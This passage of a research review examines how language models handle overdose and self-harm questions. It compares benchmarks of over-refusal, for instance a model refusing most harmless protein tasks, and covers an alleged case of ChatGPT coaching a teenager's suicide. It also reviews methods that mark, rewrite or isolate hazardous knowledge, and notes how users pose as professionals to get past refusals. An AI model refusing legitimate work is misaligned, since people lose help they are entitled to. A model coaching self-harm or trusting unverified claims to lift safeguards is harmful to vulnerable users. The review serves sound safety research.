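| Model | Harmless tasks refused | Highest-risk tasks refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
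| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Claude Opus 4.6 already refused all of the highest-risk tasks, so almost all of the extra refusals in Opus 4.7 were of legitimate work. J counts refusals of the highest-risk tasks as correct, which is debatable because those tasks also had a research purpose. But refusing three-quarters of the tasks on ordinary human proteins is hard to defend.

These refusals may come from a filter rather than the model itself. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which they consider consistent with a filter that uses a few standard messages. If a filter is responsible, Anthropic could change the refusal rate without retraining the model.

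Zhang and colleagues' set of 31,920 health prompts is more relevant to questions about overdose than protein design is. The prompts resemble harmful ones but should be safe to answer, and self-harm is one of the seven categories. The researchers tested 30 models and put the prompts that at least ten models refused into a "hard" set of about 1,000.

| Model | Self-harm prompts refused (hard set) | All hard prompts refused |
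|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.7% | 49.7% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen-Max | 0% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues chose the prompts in the hard set because models had refused them, and the set makes up only about 3% of all the prompts, so the rates are less alarming than they look. The self-harm percentages are consistent with a set of 71 prompts, which gives each a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

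The prompts also may not all deserve answers. A language model produced them by rewriting harmful requests, and the researchers kept any that at least four of seven safety classifiers labelled harmless. One prompt outside the self-harm category is a request for help making skin images to support a false story about a mole, which a model might reasonably refuse. The researchers also detected refusals by keyword, so an answer that declined one detail and then gave useful advice could count as a refusal, which would unfairly penalise safe completion.

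A low refusal rate isn't enough either. Qwen-Max refused almost none of the hard prompts, but it gave a partial or full answer to only about 70% of them. It was also worse than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models at refusing truly harmful requests.

Evidence is mixed on whether models that give fewer unsafe answers also refuse more harmless requests, as developers often assume. An earlier benchmark cited by Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between models' safety and their over-refusal. But in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers across 21 open-weight models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible. Even so, one model did badly on both measures, refusing 40.7% of harmless prompts and answering 11.7% of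 harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.8% and 0.16%.

None of their tests was medical. A Qwen model that appears to be the same one gave unsafe answers to 20.7% of the MedHarm questions. The judges and questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a good general safety score is poor evidence of how a model handles dangerous medical questions.

Caution may keep useful medical advice from people who have already harmed themselves. In one IatroBench scenario about caring for a self-harm wound, the models' answers covered only 47.2% of the actions that Gringras considered critical. That figure comes from just six answers and doesn't distinguish refusals from ordinary omissions.

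### Questions about suicide in deployed assistants

In 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and colleagues tested for both kinds of error with one set of questions. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions related to suicide, 100 times each, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). Thirteen clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had rated how risky each question would be to answer, which gave five levels from very low to very high.

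Two researchers coded each response as direct if it gave specific information in reply to the question, and as non-direct if it deflected, generalised or refused. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* reports that no chatbot gave a direct answer to any very high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones, such as requests for statistics, while Gemini answered only 25% of them.

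The chatbots were less consistent between these extremes. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), one of the researchers says that ChatGPT answered one high-risk question every time. Claude answered some of the high-risk questions. A public-health researcher might also ask the factual question that ChatGPT answered, so it isn't obvious that an assistant should always refuse it. The study had clinicians rate the danger of answering but did not rate the harm of refusing.

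The models have changed since then, but more recent results aren't clearly better. In March 2026 tests by Cantor and colleagues, the models sometimes answered the riskiest questions directly, even in the apps. The two studies may have grouped their questions differently, so the rise from zero direct answers doesn't prove that assistants got worse. In *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*, McBain told 404 Media that companies could point to transparent benchmarks and users could check them.

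Separate questions are also a poor model of a long, personal conversation. On the day the RAND study appeared, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning and taking his own life, according to an Associated Press report in the Arizona Daily Star. Filing a lawsuit doesn't establish that the allegation is true.

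If the allegation is accurate, the assistant failed in two ways. Helping with planning requires some knowledge of methods, which filtering or unlearning might have removed. The coaching would come from the model's behavioral tendencies, which removing facts doesn't fix, and a test that starts a new conversation for every question would miss it.

### How people experience a refusal

Benchmarks usually count a refusal of a dangerous request as a success, whatever happens to the user next. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals by surveying 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 professionals, then interviewing 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Their definition of a refusal includes replies that steer the conversation elsewhere, as safe completions sometimes do.

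The professionals rated refusals slightly more favourably than the users did (4.07 against 3.64 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful). Across both groups, participants expected the effects to be worse in the first few hours (3.49) than over the following days or months (4.07). All these averages are close to the middle of the scale. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support, and the refusals that participants rated came from news stories and online discussions, where bad experiences are probably overrepresented.

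The interviews show more about what goes wrong. Several users had come to treat the assistant as a friend or confidant, so a sudden standard message felt like a rejection. One professional warned that a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Softer replies didn't always solve this. A gentle change of subject left one user unsure what had happened, and she preferred a blunt refusal because it was at least easy to recognise.

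Referrals to professional help also had mixed results. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right, and pointed out that he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre. Another avoided crisis lines because she feared the police would come. The professionals generally supported referrals anyway, since they considered a model's unpredictable advice too risky in a crisis.

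Both groups wanted the assistant to ask what the person meant before refusing. They also preferred a refusal that cited the system's limits to one that suggested the user had done something wrong. These suggestions are sensible, but the study is small and didn't test whether they reduce harm. It also concerns emotional support more than requests for information about methods. An assistant can withhold the figure for drug X and still keep talking to the person who asked.

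### The same question from a toxicologist and from a person in crisis

A toxicologist and a person in crisis might both ask, "How much of drug X is dangerous for an adult?" An assistant that sees only that message has to treat them alike. The rest of the conversation may help it tell them apart, but less than one might expect.

Suppose 1,000 people ask the question and 10 of them are in crisis. Earlier in the conversation, 6 of those 10 show signs of despair, as do about 20 (2%) of the other 990. An assistant that refuses whenever it detects despair would refuse about 26 people, only 23% of them in crisis, and would give the figure to the other 4 people in crisis. Refusing everyone would protect all 10 but needlessly refuse the other 990.

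A safe completion makes these mistakes less harmful. The assistant can ask what has happened, explain when to call a poison centre and check whether the person is safe, which is reasonable for nearly anyone who asks. This gives a parent whose child has swallowed a tablet the help they most need, but it doesn't give the toxicologist the figure she needs.

A clinician could say who she is, but anyone could make the same claim. IatroBench suggests that models give more information to users who write as doctors, and many of MedHarm's harmful questions exploit this by imitating professionals. An assistant that believes every such claim gives a determined user an easy way around its refusals, but one that believes none of them is of little use to clinicians.

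With verified clinical access, the model would not have to make this decision. A hospital or poison centre would confirm who its staff are, and the developer would let their accounts receive treatment thresholds that the public assistant withholds. The public assistant could then be stricter without making the clinical one worse. Refusal training suits this arrangement because it leaves the knowledge in the model, so the developer can use the same weights for both groups and vary the instructions or filters. A filtered model would need further training or a reference database to give clinicians the same information.

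Verification confirms only a person's job, and a verified clinician can still be in crisis. As with a separate filtered model, parents and crisis-line volunteers would still depend on the public version. Verification also would not protect an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the account system.

Rules based on age are easier to justify for treatment thresholds, because teenagers rarely need these figures for work. An assistant could withhold them from users under 18 and involve a parent or emergency service sooner when it detects danger. It would still have to answer some urgent questions fully, such as what a 16-year-old babysitter should do when a toddler swallows a tablet. The rule also depends on knowing the user's age. Teenagers can lie if the developer relies on what users state, and estimating age from messages will deny some adults answers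 they need. Even a perfect age check would not extend these protections to adults in crisis, who account for most suicides.

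## Rewriting, marking or isolating the knowledge instead of deleting it

Deleting the threshold for drug X from a model withholds it from nurses as well as people in crisis, while refusal training leaves it in a model that often can't tell the two groups apart. Some researchers have tried to avoid this choice by rewriting harmful text before a model learns from it, marking the text so that the model handles it differently, or confining the resulting knowledge to a part of the model they can later remove. Their experiments cover toxic language, many kinds of harmful requests and hazardous biology, but none tests overdose or poisoning separately.

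### Rewriting harmful text before training

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-weight models on altered versions of it. They used a language model to rewrite passages scoring 1 to 3 to explain the risks and context, often as a lesson or conversation. They turned passages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and turned these dialogues into articles on ethics. They also scattered a warning tag through unsafe text. When the trained model writes, an optional search procedure checks how likely the tag is to follow each possible continuation and drops the half where it is most likely.

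Right after safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then trained them on school maths problems, because ordinary training of this kind often weakens refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
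| With harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With articles on ethics added | 20.0% |
| With the warning tag added | 8.4% |

The model trained only on safe text did worst on the test, which measures how often a model complies with a request. This fits the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering removes precise knowledge better than it changes propensities. The result doesn't show that deleting self-harm instructions would backfire, because a model without the figure for drug X might agree to provide it but be unable to do so accurately.

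Maini and colleagues report that rewriting barely changed scores on standard tests of science, common sense, maths and general knowledge. One of the tests, MMLU, includes some medical questions, but they don't report a separate score for those. They mention a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests in their introduction, but found no increase when they tested 300 harmless requests that looked harmful.

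Rewriting could harm a model's medical competence by losing details. In one published example, a web page about a postcard names the town and year of a lynching. The rewritten version is a conversation between a child and a parent, and the published excerpt gives neither. If a developer's classifier sent a poisons handbook through the same process, a treatment threshold might become general advice to be careful. A faithful rewrite would keep the threshold, but then the model would still learn it. Rewriting is therefore better suited to pages that romanticise suicide, where the tone causes the harm and clinicians don't need the original. Rewriting also produces a single model for everyone. A developer could switch off the search procedure for clinicians, but that wouldn't restore a figure missing from the training text.

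Some evidence supports keeping bad examples unaltered. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares models trained on clean text with models trained on a mixture that includes toxic text. With 10% toxic text, a model scored 49.5 and 46.1 on two measures of toxicity, worse than the clean model's 41.4 and 31.2. But it was easier to correct, and a prompt designed to reduce toxicity lowered its scores to 29.1 and 24.8. A developer might similarly keep some examples of encouragement to self-harm so that the model can learn to recognise and avoid it. The result doesn't support keeping instructions, because toxicity is mostly a way of writing, while the figure for drug X is a fact.

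### Marking hazardous sentences

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) teach a model hazardous answers, but only in the presence of a special marker that users never get. They call the method Token Inoculation.

They start with a finished chat model and 5,000 papers on hazardous biology. To decide which sentences to mark, they collect sentences that contain terms for laboratory manipulation and others that contain clinical words such as "patient" and "symptom". They convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average each group. The hazard score of a sentence x is

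s(x) = cos(e(x), m − c)

where e(x) is the sentence's list of numbers, and m and c are the averages for the laboratory and clinical groups. A high score means that the sentence resembles laboratory text more than clinical text. They put the marker in front of every sentence that scores above 0.15, which is 40.5% of them, and continue the model's pretraining on the marked papers and some encyclopaedia text.

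They then fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with their answers, placing the marker directly before each answer. For 500 of the same questions, they add a second example without the marker, in which the model refuses. The training set also includes about 7,000 ordinary examples. The model learns to give the hazardous answer after the marker and to refuse without it.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over three training runs. The last column combines general biology, virology and subjects outside science. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

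| Method | Hazardous biology | Average of general subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| Marking | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Lee and colleagues also combine safety and usefulness into one score:

2SU ÷ (S + U)

Here S is the share of accuracy on hazardous material that the method removes, and U is the share of accuracy it preserves on virology, the closest retained domain. For marking, S is 1 − 17.9 ÷ 79.2, or 0.77. Virology accuracy fell from 53.6% to 48.2%, so U is 0.90 and the combined score is 0.83. RMU scored 0.69, which implies that it kept only about two-thirds of the model's virology accuracy, even though it kept 91% of the general average.

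Marking had the best combined score on all five models tested, but its harm to general performance varied. On Llama 3.1-8B, the average score on general subjects fell from 71.9% to 56.2%. On the smallest Qwen model it fell from 63.9% to 49.8%, a larger drop than RMU caused. The comparison with plain refusal training is also less certain than it looks in the table, because refusal training's results differed greatly from one run to the next. On Phi-4-14B, refusal training scored 0.76, close to marking's 0.79.

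The researchers repeated the test with open questions because chat app users don't supply four possible answers. Three judge models checked each answer for procedures, quantities and other usable hazardous detail. The third column counts the answers that at least one judge flagged.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions answered with usable detail | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly |
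|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0% | 24.7% |
| Marking | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |

RMU made the model answer wrongly instead of refusing, and a wrong answer can still contain dangerous information. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were most hazardous, 38.7% of the RMU model's answers included usable detail, compared with 8.5% with marking and 2.8% with refusal training alone.

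Marking's advantage in virology is less certain. The exam has 166 virology questions, so the marked model answered about eight more correctly than the RMU model, and each model was run only once. The marked model also refused about 50 of the 166 questions, though they were legitimate.

### Whether a model refuses better if it knows more

Lee and colleagues suspect that their model refuses more precisely because it knows what the hazardous answer would be. They measure this precision, or selectivity, as

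1 − (share of benign questions refused ÷ share of hazardous questions refused)

A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. In the open-question test, marking scores 0.66 and plain refusal training 0.49.

To test the idea, the researchers varied how many of the 2,000 hazardous answers were correct, from 30% to 100%, and left the refusals unchanged. Models trained on more correct answers retained more hazardous knowledge, which the researchers measured by supplying the marker. Across 24 runs, selectivity rose with retained knowledge (correlation 0.54), though with so few runs the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. In 15 runs with longer answers, the correlation was 0.68. Because the researchers set the share of correct answers themselves, this is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models. But training on false answers might make a model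 worse at distinguishing questions for some reason other than the loss of hazardous knowledge.

This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's results, but the tasks were different. Their token-filtered model, which learned to refuse health questions without refusing many ordinary ones, only had to recognise a whole field missing from its training data, while the marked model had to separate two neighbouring kinds of biology. Distinguishing a nurse's question about drug X from one asked by a person in crisis is closer to the marked model's task.

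If the finding also applies to knowledge of overdose, deleting that knowledge could make a model's refusals clumsier. That would be a reason to keep enough toxicology for the model to recognise a dangerous question, but not necessarily to teach it practical instructions, because the experiment didn't compare different kinds of hazardous knowledge.

### Marks on the wrong sentences

The hazard score depends on wording, so it is sometimes wrong. Lee and colleagues use a paper on immune disorders as an example, and in it the marker precedes a sentence about which immune cells control a very common virus. A doctor might need that fact, and it is hard to see how anyone could misuse it.

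Marking 86% of sentences made the model worse at virology, while marking only 25% let it answer more hazardous questions correctly. When the papers had no marks and the marker was used only in fine-tuning, accuracy on hazardous questions was 36.9% instead of 17.9%. The best share of sentences to mark was about 40% for multiple-choice questions and 65% for open questions.

A similar score for self-harm might compare instructional with clinical wording. It would probably class a poisons handbook as clinical and leave its threshold for drug X unmarked, but mark a forensic report written in less clinical language. The developer would still have to decide which questions the public version should refuse. But wrongly marking a passage does less lasting damage than wrongly deleting it, because a hospital whose requests carry the marker can still get the answer, although a parent using the public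 version can't.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Marking hazardous knowledge leaves it in the same weights as everything else. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests selective gradient masking, which is meant to store a chosen subject in weights reserved for it. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. They reserved a small part of every layer for it, including 64 of the layer's 4,096 hidden units, and treated each article according to its label.

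| Label | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently not biology | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Training on biology articles adjusts only the reserved weights, so setting those weights to zero afterwards should remove most of what the model learned from the articles.

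The method's main attraction is that it tolerates missed labels. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, without a label. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

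965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1, because the model would learn from all of it. Labelled Spanish text trains the reserved weights to handle Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish text then changes those weights the most. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

The same attraction probably harms neighbouring subjects. The next table gives each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means the model predicts text no better than an ordinary model trained with 62% of the compute. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

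| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Selective gradient masking used the same biology labels as the narrow filter but did over five times as much damage to neighbouring subjects. Medical articles contain much biology, so some of what they taught the model presumably went into the reserved weights too. Similarly, an unlabelled guideline on treating overdoses might resemble the labelled self-harm text closely enough for some of its content to go into those weights. The method's ability to capture knowledge from similar unlabelled text, which helps when the labelling misses a page of instructions, could then also remove some related clinical knowledge.

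In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 800 million weights and separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the corpus. When some of the text lacked labels, switching off the module removed far more of the subject knowledge than filtering did. One training run could replace five separate filtered models, using a fifth of the compute. The results held for models of up to 5 billion weights.

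Separate modules would suit the distinction between clinical facts and practical instruction. A developer could put treatment thresholds in a module for poison centres and planning advice in one that no user can access. But the four subjects in the experiment have little in common, and separating two kinds of text about the same drug is much harder.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Both of these methods require training a new model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

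The researchers first find the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. They add copies of eight of these experts to each layer and weaken the originals. They then train the model further, updating only the copies on hazardous text, only the original experts on general text, and the router on both. Finally, they delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

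The table shows the results on Intern-S2, one of three models tested. The second row shows the effect of applying the same RMU step to the original model without moving anything. The last column shows results after 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training with most biology and health material left out.

| Version | Hazardous biology | Biology and health subjects | Other exam subjects | Hazardous biology after more training |
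|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | 88.7% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| RMU alone | 33.3% | 85.8% | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| Experts removed, then RMU | 29.6% | 68.2% | 83.2% | 55.0% |

Removing the experts from Intern-S2 lowered scores by 20 points in the ten biology and health subjects and by only about one point elsewhere. Scores in those ten subjects fell by similar amounts on the other two models, from 86.9% to 66.9% on Qwen3.5 and from 81.5% to 59.8% on Gemma 4. RMU alone removed nearly as much hazardous knowledge from Intern-S2 and left the neighbouring subjects almost intact, but on Gemma a separately tuned version of RMU damaged them as much as removing the experts did.

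In exchange, the removable experts make the removal harder to undo with further training. With RMU alone, ordinary training restored nearly all the hazardous knowledge. The 55.0% score slightly overstates the new method's durability, because the researchers did the extra training with the removable experts still in place and deleted them afterwards. Somebody who downloads the public version can't do that, and when the researchers trained that version directly, its score rose to 64.6%.

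A 20-point loss in biology and health would be a clear failure for a self-harm filter, but more precise labels might reduce it. Jin and colleagues treated the whole collection of hazardous papers as text to move, whereas Lee and colleagues marked only 40.5% of the sentences in a sample from it. Much of the unmarked text is ordinary biology, which training may have moved into the removable experts along with the hazardous parts. A developer who labelled whole toxicology papers as self-harm text could expect a similar result.

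### Serving clinicians and the public from one model

Marking is the easiest way to serve both groups, because the developer's server can add the marker to each reply for a verified hospital account and leave it out for everyone else. The next table shows both versions of the marked Qwen2.5-14B. Lee and colleagues ran this test in chat format, so the scores differ slightly from the earlier ones.

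| Version | Hazardous biology | Virology | General biology | Subjects outside science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 53.6% | 89.6% | 79.4% |
| With the marker (clinicians) | 80.4% | 53.6% | 84.9% | 89.1% |
| Without it (the public) | 10.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% | 89.2% |

The clinicians' version lost almost nothing, but the public version refused 20.4% of general biology questions and 25.3% of virology questions, even though it was supposed to keep both subjects. If the same method were applied to self-harm, the public version could refuse to answer parents who ask about a swallowed tablet.

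Users couldn't unlock the model by typing the marker themselves, because the model had learned to respond to it only at the start of its own reply. It refused hazardous questions slightly more often when the marker appeared in the user's message. The developer can also add more refusal training against disguised requests without disabling the clinicians' version. After such training, the model answered 43.6% of the open hazardous questions correctly with the marker, about as many as the original model did, and 1.3% without it.

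None of this protects an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the weights can insert the marker. The researchers restrict their claims to models that a developer serves from its own computers. Even there, a server error that added the marker to ordinary accounts would expose all the restricted knowledge at once.

Removable weights don't have this weakness, since the developer can release the public version and keep the removed part. How well the full model serves clinicians depends on the method. With the standard settings in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the full model had an 85% compute penalty in biology even before the researchers removed anything, because so few weights were allowed to learn it. Looser settings cut this to 30%, and the public version still had an 88% penalty after the removal. Jin and colleagues got better results with their full models, which scored only 2.3 to 6.0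 points below ordinary ones on the hazardous tests after the extra training, so a poison centre could use such a model with little loss.

Parents and crisis-line volunteers would still get the public version. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to let a public model use hazardous knowledge without stating it. The researchers train small add-on networks only on harmful answers from different categories, then use 800 safe and informative answers to train a router that combines the networks. For psychological harm, the share of safe answers rose from 20.5% to 93.7%, and a judge model also rated the safe answers as more informative. When the researchers trained the add-ons on refusals instead, the system refused nearly everything, so the harmful answers must have contributed something useful.

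The starting model had little resistance to harmful requests, so part of this improvement was easy to achieve. The judge also didn't compare the answers with clinical references. To apply this approach to self-harm knowledge, a developer would have to collect harmful answers about self-harm and train a network to produce them. If the weights became public, anyone could run that network without the router.
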